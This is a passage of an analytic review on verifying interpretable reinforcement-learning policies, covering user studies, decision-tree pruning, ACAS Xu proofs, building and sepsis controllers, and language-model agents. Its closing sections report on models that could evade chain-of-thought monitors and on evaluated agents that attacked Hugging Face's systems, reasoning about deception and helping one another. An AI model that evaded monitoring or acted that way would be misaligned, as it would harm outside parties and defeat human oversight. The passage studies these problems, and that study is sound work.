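Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun fault by testing, without a readable policy. A tester could have found the Pong shortcut too, since the game has only three moving objects and hiding the opponent is an obvious test. Yet researchers had been using Atari games as a benchmark for about a decade, and Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown. Researchers had little reason to look for it because the scores were good and the importance maps were plausible.

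The tree showed which test to run. This kind of guidance is more useful in complicated environments, where there are more possible tests. There are 6 ways to remove one or two objects from a set of 3, but 465 ways from a set of 30, and a tester might also want to change colours, speeds and starting positions. Even when the policy is a neural network, named objects make such tests easier to design because they give the tester a list of things to change.

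Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose shortcuts explicitly in agents whose policies nobody can read. Readable agents also need such tests, because testing can include the extractor and because a drop in score is obvious even to someone who would not have recognised the fault in a tree. The SCoBots agents had readable trees, but they had to be tested on altered games to find out how much their scores would drop.

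A fair comparison would give one group of people the trees and another group a set of altered games, then count the faults each group found in the same time. Neither the SCoBots nor the SYMPOL study did this. In both, the people who spotted the fault in the tree had built the agent.

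## Studies of whether people can check a readable policy

People who did not build an agent, such as auditors or operators, often have to check its safety, but researchers have rarely tested whether they can. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented formal specifications (statements in logic of what a system must do) as interpretable by humans. Three of the 25 papers cited social-science research to support the claim, and none tested whether anyone besides their authors could interpret the specifications.

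### Judging rules for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. Some came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that works with specifications and proofs. The researchers classed thirteen as familiar with the field. They lowered some participants' self-ratings of familiarity because a few had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

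Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification that the blue team's plan had to satisfy. To win, a blue agent must reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plans that satisfy it lose, or no plan can satisfy it.

The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to operators such as "always" and "eventually". An invented example shows how one can go wrong:

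$$G_{[0,10]}(d_{\text{red}} > 1)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,10]}(\text{at flag})\ \wedge\ F_{[10,20]}(\text{at home})$$

G means "at every step in this range", F means "at some step in this range", and d_red is the distance to the nearest red agent. Many plans that satisfy this formula win the game. But the rule about red agents ends at step 10, so a plan that runs into a red agent at step 14 on the way home also satisfies the formula. The correct answer is therefore that blue can lose, even though every term in the formula has a plain meaning.

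Participants learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then each judged whether 30 specifications, drawn at random from a set of 60, were valid. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

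Participants tended to judge specifications valid even when they weren't. They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse error in a safety check, because it approves a system that can fail. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules allow.

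### Format, complexity and expertise

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. The English version had no symbols, so unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the errors. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference between formats, but would probably have detected one large enough to make people's answers reliable.

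People tended to like the text best, but only by a small margin. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. Asking users which format they find clearest is therefore a poor way to choose one for safety checks.

Complexity had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. The specifications covered a narrow range, from 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, and Siu and colleagues point out that all but the simplest robot behaviours would need longer ones.

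Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rankings, and scores varied widely among the people who knew the field. These people were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants without that background were slightly more confident when they were right, by 0.12 standard deviations. Thirteen people are too few to show that experts in general can't tell when they are wrong, but the result doesn't support relying on an expert's confidence.

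Earlier studies had tested only people with some training in formal methods. According to Siu and colleagues, students in a 2014 study of Z, another specification language, were right 89% of the time when recognising symbols, 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2023 study in which people judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in capture the flag, perhaps partly because there were only two possible answers. In two of the three rounds, people again had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula.

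### What the result means for policies and proofs

A specification allows many plans, whereas a decision-tree policy gives one action for each state, so following a tree from a known state should be much easier than judging a specification. Checking whether the tree is ever dangerous is harder, because it requires considering every state the agent could reach, just as judging a specification requires considering every plan it allows.

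The result also matters for formal proofs, because a person has to write or approve the property that a solver proves. Given a correct definition of winning, a solver could in principle have answered all 60 questions without error. But if nobody notices that the rule about red agents ends at step 10, the proof will be sound and the agent can still run into a red agent at step 14.

Siu and colleagues do not apply their percentages directly to validating real robots, because the task was new to all the participants and nobody faced a penalty for approving a bad specification. They suggest asking people to pick the valid specification out of several, showing example runs beside the rules, and training checkers to look for violations, as auditors do. All three suggestions seem sensible, but the 2023 experiment did not test them.

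### Following a tree in Ms. Pac-Man

Qian and colleagues tested the simpler question of whether people could work out which action a decision tree selects. They used the ReShap tree for Ms. Pac-Man, which has 16 unnamed features. They had fitted the tree to the states and actions from 1,000 episodes of the trained agent's play.

They also used Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributed to the agent's decisions. Suppose a policy's score is 0 when neither speed nor angle is known, 2 when only speed is known, 1 when only angle is known and 5 when both are. Learning the speed adds 2 to the score if the angle is unknown and 4 if it is already known, so the speed's Shapley value is the average, 3. The angle's value is likewise 2, and the two values add up to the full score of 5.

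ReShap uses Shapley values to describe the agent but not to fit the tree. They had a larger role in an earlier method, SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025), which is unrelated to SILVA, the first name of iTRACE. SILVER groups states with similar Shapley values, finds points on the boundaries between the groups, and fits a simple model to those points. It was limited to two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to more actions by labeling each boundary point with the action the trained agent would choose there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, so they fitted their tree to just 36 points, whereas a single leaf of the later ReShap tree covers 76,141 recorded states.

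Qian and Zhao had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50. In both studies, participants received feature values and a tree, inferred the action in four trials, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One of the published ReShap questions gives 6,187.5 for feature 2, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,892.5 for feature 12. Qian and Zhao's tree answers it in three steps:

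1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.6, so go left and select action 7.

The ReShap tree first tests feature 13, but the questions give no value for that feature, so they seem to be for the earlier tree. It is unclear which tree the 50 participants used.

Four trials like this can show whether people can follow a path through a tree. Fifty people answering four questions each produce 200 answers, but these cover only four states, so one confusing question could lower the average by up to 25 percentage points. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves "human comprehension and trust", but comprehension here means comparing numbers correctly. Since the features had no names, participants had little basis for deciding how much to trust the tree.

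### Predicting an agent's next move

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with named features, by a different team from the one that studied clusters in Ninja. Its 29 participants watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation of its current one, and predicted again.

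The researchers used four kinds of explanation. For the first, they distilled the agent's behaviour into a decision tree and had a language model turn the current state's path through the tree into an explanation. For the second, they gave the language model examples of the agent's states and actions instead of a path. The third was the path itself, written out as plain text, and a human expert wrote the fourth.

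The language model's explanation of the path multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4.0 compared with no explanation, and by 18 compared with the plain-text path. If people had been right half the time with no explanation, a fourfold increase in the odds would raise them to 80%. The language model's explanation did about as well as the expert's.

If those two ratios are comparable, people did considerably worse with the plain-text path than with no explanation at all, although the researchers' hypotheses did not include that comparison. The path tested things anyone can understand, such as whether the agent had explored a room. Named features and a short path were apparently not enough, and people also needed to be told what the tests meant together.

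A path also describes only the current decision. Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 predict the next action of agents that put rescue first. It was right in 80% of cases when the agent was still some way from its goal, but in only 40% when the current action would complete the goal, because the path contained little about what came next. Although each figure is based on only 20 cases, the same limitation applies to any tree, so checking one decision does not check the next.

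When a language model translates the path into fluent English, it can include false statements. Participants marked the statements they thought were wrong, and their marks had no significant relationship to the real errors. The study therefore offers no evidence that readers would catch a false explanation, but its data are too imprecise to fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect such errors. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a plausible range of about 0.26 to 10 given its standard error, so participants may have had some real ability to spot errors that the study didn't detect. In interviews, some participants said they had preferred an explanation that they could see didn't match the agent's strategy, because it might have been right for some other strategy.

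### Predicting an action and noticing a bad policy

In the search-and-rescue study, some agents explored every room before they cleared any rubble, even though a victim might be underneath. A participant who predicted that such an agent would walk past the rubble answered correctly. Nobody asked participants whether this behavior was acceptable, which is the main question for a safety check.

In an extreme case from ReShap, one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took action 8 in all 173,506 of its recorded states, so its tree has a single leaf. Anyone who saw the tree could predict the agent perfectly, so it would get a perfect score on a test of prediction, even though always taking the same action is plainly a bad way to play Ms. Pac-Man.

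People can also notice a fault in a policy without being able to predict the agent's next action. For example, someone who sees that a policy has no test for obstacles knows enough not to use the agent.

Overall accuracy can be high even when people miss every fault. If 95 of 100 policies are safe, a checker who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the five dangerous ones. Siu and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of their specifications invalid and reporting the results for valid and invalid ones separately. Greydanus and colleagues' 2017 study also came close to testing fault detection by asking 31 students to pick the more robust of two agents, but the students used saliency maps rather than readable rules. None of these experiments asked outsiders to find a fault planted in a readable policy.

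The claims in the technical papers therefore have uneven support. When Bastani and colleagues called their trees verifiable in 2018, they meant that a solver could check them, and no human study is evidence against that. Li and colleagues, who rely on an earlier user study of similar trees, mean that a person can inspect and judge a decision. This is plausible for a single decision in a small tree, but much less plausible for finding one bad case among thousands, because participants in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve rules that allowed failure.

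The SCoBots and SYMPOL results show that people can find a real fault by reading a tree. But those readers knew the environment and had built the agent, and nobody has recorded how often researchers in the same position read a faulty tree and missed the fault. Siu and colleagues recommend that their field stop describing formal specifications as inherently interpretable until there is better evidence, and the same caution seems fair for policies.

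### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace them. They distilled neural network agents into about 40,000 simpler policies for 16 tasks, in the form of weighted sums, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several features) and small neural networks. They then measured each policy's run time, as a proxy for the effort of working through one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

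They first had to write every policy in the same plain form, with each calculation spelled out. Otherwise the scores mostly reflected the software library, and policies of the same type scored almost the same whatever their size. One such program drives MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With position x and velocity v, it calculates a score for each action:

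$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The program takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02 instead, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up its swing.

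The run time roughly reflects the effort a person needs to do these six multiplications with a calculator, but not the effort of realising that the rule builds up a swing or working out whether the car ever reaches the top. Kohler and colleagues also note that an operator may have to reread the policy at every step until the episode ends, so the effort for one decision may not be the right unit.

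No type of policy was best in every environment. A small neural network gave the best balance between return and either measure of readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. LunarLander policies could be simplified up to a point without lowering their return, and Pong policies had to reach a minimum level of simplicity to solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. Designers therefore can't assume that decision trees are always the best choice or that a readable policy must perform worse.

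The number of state features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be. In a model that predicted the scores from properties of the task, the number of features accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for run time and 36% for size. This is partly because a weighted sum or a neural network needs more multiplications when it has more inputs. Sixteen tasks are also a small sample for ranking such properties.

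Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which had 20 features, but none of the policies solved Seaquest, an underwater shooting game with 180. All of those features described objects in the game, so naming them did not make the problem small enough for these policies to solve. This is some of the best evidence for choosing features carefully, as Raman and colleagues tried to do. A readable policy for Seaquest may still exist, since only about 400 of the 40,000 policies played Atari games and the trees had at most 128 nodes.

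### Whether the stand-ins measure readability

Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by comparing them with earlier user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. The run-time results agree with those studies, because trees ran faster than neural networks. The size results differ, because a neural network can take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues count this as support too, since it fits Lipton's point about compact networks and very deep trees. But the comparison is a weak test if both results count as support. The earlier studies also concerned classification models rather than policies, and in the capture-the-flag experiment a tree format gave no significant advantage.

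The measures are more convincing as predictors of how hard a policy is for software to verify. For each environment, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries about neural network policies. Each query gives a range of states and a range of actions, and a solver determines whether any state in the first range leads to an action in the second. In LunarLander, a useful query would test whether the craft ever thrusts towards the ground when already close to it.

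When the solver proved that no such state exists, the time it took grew roughly exponentially as the networks became slower to run and larger to store. This is consistent with the fact that each added ReLU neuron can double the number of cases in a proof. A small network is therefore much easier to verify, whether or not it is easier for a person to read.

Kohler and colleagues used random queries because, as they acknowledge, writing queries that cover all the risks is an open problem. The timings measure how quickly a solver answers a query, but people still have to work out which queries to run.

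### Pruning trees until people can read them

A tree can also start large and shrink. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled neural network agents into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then removed branches, with the number of leaves as their measure of readability. Their best method in most environments works like this:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
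2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree. If its average return has fallen too far, restore the batch, split it in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge any two neighbouring leaves that select the same action, and repeat until nothing more can go.

The results for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls show how much a tree can shrink:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation | Share of the original network's return |
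|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70.4% |

A tree with 32 leaves fits on one printed page, and it did better than the tree with 126. Returns vary so much between episodes that the exact ranking means little, but the smaller tree clearly kept much of the performance.

Ringer and Tokic say that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that researchers still need controlled user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

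Removing the least-visited branches has a further drawback for safety, because those branches handle rare events. Ringer and Tokic know that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the return after each cut. That check catches a harmful cut only if it noticeably lowers the average return. Suppose a branch prevents a crash that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 episodes and reduce the return by 200 points. Removing the branch lowers the average return by 0.2 points, which is far too little to notice when the standard deviation is about 95.

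The reader then sees a small tree with no sign that anything is missing. The capture-the-flag participants did badly on a similar problem, since they tended to approve rules that still allowed a loss. Ringer and Tokic record every cut they accept, so a reviewer could search the deleted branches for the one that prevented the crash.

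## Evidence from aircraft, buildings, hospitals and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far play games, where a wrong action loses points. Researchers have also trained policies for aircraft, buildings and hospital patients. These policies have an advantage over an agent that plays Pong from the screen, because their inputs are measurements that already have names. The ones described below were tested only in simulation or on past records. Language-model agents are in real use, and their inputs are words.

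### Aircraft: what a solver proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed the best advisory for each situation in advance. The resulting table is more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

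This early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network receives five named features: the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), its direction (θ), its relative heading (ψ), and the speeds of both aircraft. But people can't read the rule that turns these features into an advisory, because each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered it impossible for people to reason about large networks by hand, and built a solver, *Reluplex*, to do it.

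One of their properties says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (COC). The advisory with the lowest score wins, so in symbols the property is

$$\begin{aligned}
&1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960\\
&\Rightarrow\ \text{score}(\text{COC}) > \min_{a \ne \text{COC}} \text{score}(a)
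\end{aligned}$$

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property:

1. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before ReLU and one for its value after.
2. It adds the network's weights, the input ranges and the violation (COC has the lowest score) as constraints.
3. It picks values for all the variables, then repeatedly corrects those that are outside their limits or that disagree with ReLU.
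4. If it has had to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where it is not.
5. If some set of values satisfies everything, that is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

As with the taxi's network, 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest. The property held for all 42 networks it applied to, after about eight hours of computing. (The solver used rounded arithmetic with checks on the accumulated error, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that its proofs are completely sound.)

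Because the inputs have names, a reader can also check which cases the theorem covers, and it covers fewer than its description in words. Angles run from −π to π, so headings of 3.12 and −3.12 are both almost exactly head-on, but the formula includes only 3.12.

The distances are also so short that at these speeds the aircraft, closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, meet in less than a second. In that time the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet, so if the two are already at the same height, the turn that the theorem guarantees comes too late to prevent one. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

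Their other results show what else can happen when someone checks a property:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the COC score stays below a fixed limit | holds for 41 networks, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| Same situation: COC is never the worst-scoring advisory | holds for 1 network, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | undecided for the 1 network tested | not reported |
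| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": only COC or "weak left" | fails for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The last failure was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so COC can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong in that case, and recognising this required knowledge of the system.

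### Aircraft: following the advice through a whole encounter

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked the question that Katz and colleagues had left open. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a program can run the network on each one. They then started from every possible near mid-air collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the intruder out of range.

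Bak and Tran usually needed less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near mid-air collision. These encounters ended the same way when replayed without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the direction θ jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a strong candidate for the cause. A feature with a clear meaning can still be a bad input if it gives nearly identical situations very different numbers.

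Testing would have missed much of this. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulating that many random encounters produced an average of 17 collisions at constant height but only 0.07 with changing height, so most batches with changing height would contain no collisions.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only under restricted conditions. One proof covers cases in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another fixes the speeds at 200 feet per second for that aircraft and 185 for the intruder. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had proved safety over whole encounters, but only for simplified open-source systems that its authors built as stand-ins.

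Since then, the tools for checking single decisions have become much faster. Katz and colleagues needed 110 hours for one property, whereas the annual competition for such tools allows at most six hours for all the queries in a benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that ACAS Xu was one of the smaller benchmarks, with about 13,000 parameters, while the largest had 138 million. ACAS Xu was still in use a year later, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They also tightened the rules for counterexamples, because the earlier tolerance for rounding errors could let one tool prove a property while another received credit for refuting it.

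Faster verification tools have not solved the problem of certification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out that formal verification has given strong guarantees for selected properties but has not shown that a network agrees with its table everywhere. They instead run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In their best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of entries, and the stored corrections covered the rest. For the horizontal system, the network and corrections together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

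The result is correct at every grid point but isn't guaranteed to be correct between them. Christensen and colleagues tested simplified open-source systems, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger. Their method works without a readable rule, but it requires a trusted table indexed by named quantities, which an agent that learns from images doesn't have.

### Buildings: a tree that software can correct

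*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) describes a decision tree that controls heating and cooling. An existing controller predicted room temperatures with a neural network and searched for good thermostat settings by random sampling. Under identical conditions, it chose the highest heating setting (22 °C) and the lowest (15 °C) more than 10% of the time each. An and colleagues ran this controller many times in each situation and fitted the tree to its most frequent choices. The tree's inputs were the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people present.

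With s for the room temperature, d for the other inputs and a comfort range from z₁ to z₂, they required that

$$s > z_2 \Rightarrow \pi(s,d) < s, \qquad s < z_1 \Rightarrow \pi(s,d) > s$$

If the room is too warm, the setting must be below the current temperature, and if it is too cold, above it. A program can check this without a solver because each leaf of the tree handles a fixed range of temperatures, so it only has to compare each leaf's range with its setting.

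The tree for Pittsburgh passed. In the tree for Tucson, the program found 88 leaves that failed to heat a cold room and changed their settings to the middle of the comfort range. This correction was possible because the tree's named inputs show when each leaf applies, whereas nobody could correct a neural network this way without knowing what its individual weights do.

However, the guarantee may be incomplete. As printed, the procedure checks a leaf only if its whole temperature range lies outside the comfort range. With a winter comfort range of 20 to 23.5 °C, it would skip a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C, even though that leaf also sets the action for a room at 19 °C. The accompanying text describes a broader check, so the program may not have this problem.

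The requirement also doesn't cover whether a comfortable room stays comfortable. An and colleagues used their learned model of the building to estimate how often it does, and found that about 95% of sampled states were still comfortable one step (15 minutes) later. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, but this can't be right in general. If a room passes through ten comfortable states and then gets too cold, only the last of the ten fails a one-step check, but all ten fail a ten-step check.

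An and colleagues call the trees fully interpretable, but the Tucson tree has 3,291 nodes, and the program did the reading that mattered.

All the tests took place in a simulated five-zone building during one January, with real weather data. The main reported result is that the method saved 68.4% more energy than the best earlier method. This figure seems to be the average of a gain of about 15% in Pittsburgh (149.6 against 129.6 kilowatt-hours saved a month) and one of about 121% in Tucson (71.8 against 32.5). Adding the savings from both cities before comparing the methods gives a gain of about 37%.

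### Hospitals: what the records leave out

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018, learned doses of both from intensive-care records. They evaluated it on the records of past patients. (Raman and colleagues' insulin policies of 2026 were likewise tested only in a simulator.)

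The inputs were clinical variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results, so a doctor could challenge a recommendation. If the policy recommended withholding a drug from someone whose blood pressure was dangerously low, the doctor could see that the recommendation conflicted with the reading. The policy itself was harder to understand because it sorted patients into 750 groups with similar readings and chose doses by group.

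A reader can't see a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose 200 patients have identical recorded values, but half of them look much more ill to the doctor at the bedside, who treats those patients more often. These invented numbers show what can follow:

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks fairly well | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Looks very ill | 80 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| All patients | 100 | 33 | 100 | 20 |

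Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, from 10% to 5% and from 60% to 40%. But the records don't contain the doctor's impression, so they show only that 33% of treated patients died, compared with 20% of untreated patients. Because of this hidden confounding, a policy trained on the records would learn to withhold the treatment.

The faulty rule could be a single readable line with every input named and accurately measured, and a solver could prove that the policy follows it. Evaluation on past records may not expose the fault either, because patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends may have been less ill to begin with. The best hope of catching it is a clinician who knows that the treatment works and can object because the inputs are readable.

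### Language-model agents: readable inputs and a partial record

A language-model agent receives instructions, files and web pages as text. It acts by writing text, such as a command for a computer to run. Developers train the most capable agents partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks.

Language-model agents have the most readable inputs, but readable inputs are not enough to verify their decisions. The network turns the words into a latent representation and performs billions of calculations on it before producing an action. The Pong network, with four named inputs and 515 weights and offsets, had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

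Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. People, or other models acting as monitors, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. It is better evidence than an explanation written after the fact, because the agent uses it as input for what comes next. But the network can compute things it never writes down, so the text is only a partial record of how the agent reached its decision.

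Models can differ in how much of their relevant reasoning they write down. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in monitorability, meaning how far the written reasoning reveals misbehaviour to someone checking for it.

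In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

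A model that misbehaves less often can still have more undetected violations if it is harder to monitor. In a hypothetical example, one model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 tasks and its monitor catches 9 of the violations, while another misbehaves in only 5 and its monitor catches 3. The second model's monitor misses two violations, and the first model's misses one. Real figures would be hard to obtain because nobody can directly count the violations that every check has missed.

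Future model designs may widen the gap between what models compute and what they write. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its latent representation through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing the next word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

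### What investigators learned after the Hugging Face incident

Written reasoning can still be very useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, describes how two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why.

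One investigator wrote, in a post that The Code archived, that the team had mapped out the overall story and gained a fairly good general picture of the agents' reasoning on some important questions, including how they reasoned about helping each other and about deception, and whether they knew that their behaviour was unwanted. Command logs alone would have been much weaker evidence on such questions.

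The investigators used AI systems to help them and, according to the same post, had no strong reason to think those systems would try to sabotage the work. Their account of what opaque agents did therefore depends partly on other opaque models. The investigators expected such work to get harder.

The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months. They would establish how the agents' reasoning developed during an incident and whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. Reading an agent's chain of thought can't answer the second question, because it may not record what training rewarded.

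Language-model agents satisfy the first claim in the safety case, that the policy acts on inputs people can read, at least when the text they receive is true, but this does not establish the claims that follow. With ACAS Xu, a solver could partly make up for an unreadable rule because each network had only 300 neurons and engineers could define the danger using five measured quantities. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language-model agent, or an agreed formula for "stay within the task". The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had readable inputs and the agents' written reasoning, but still had to reconstruct the agents' decisions after the harm had occurred.
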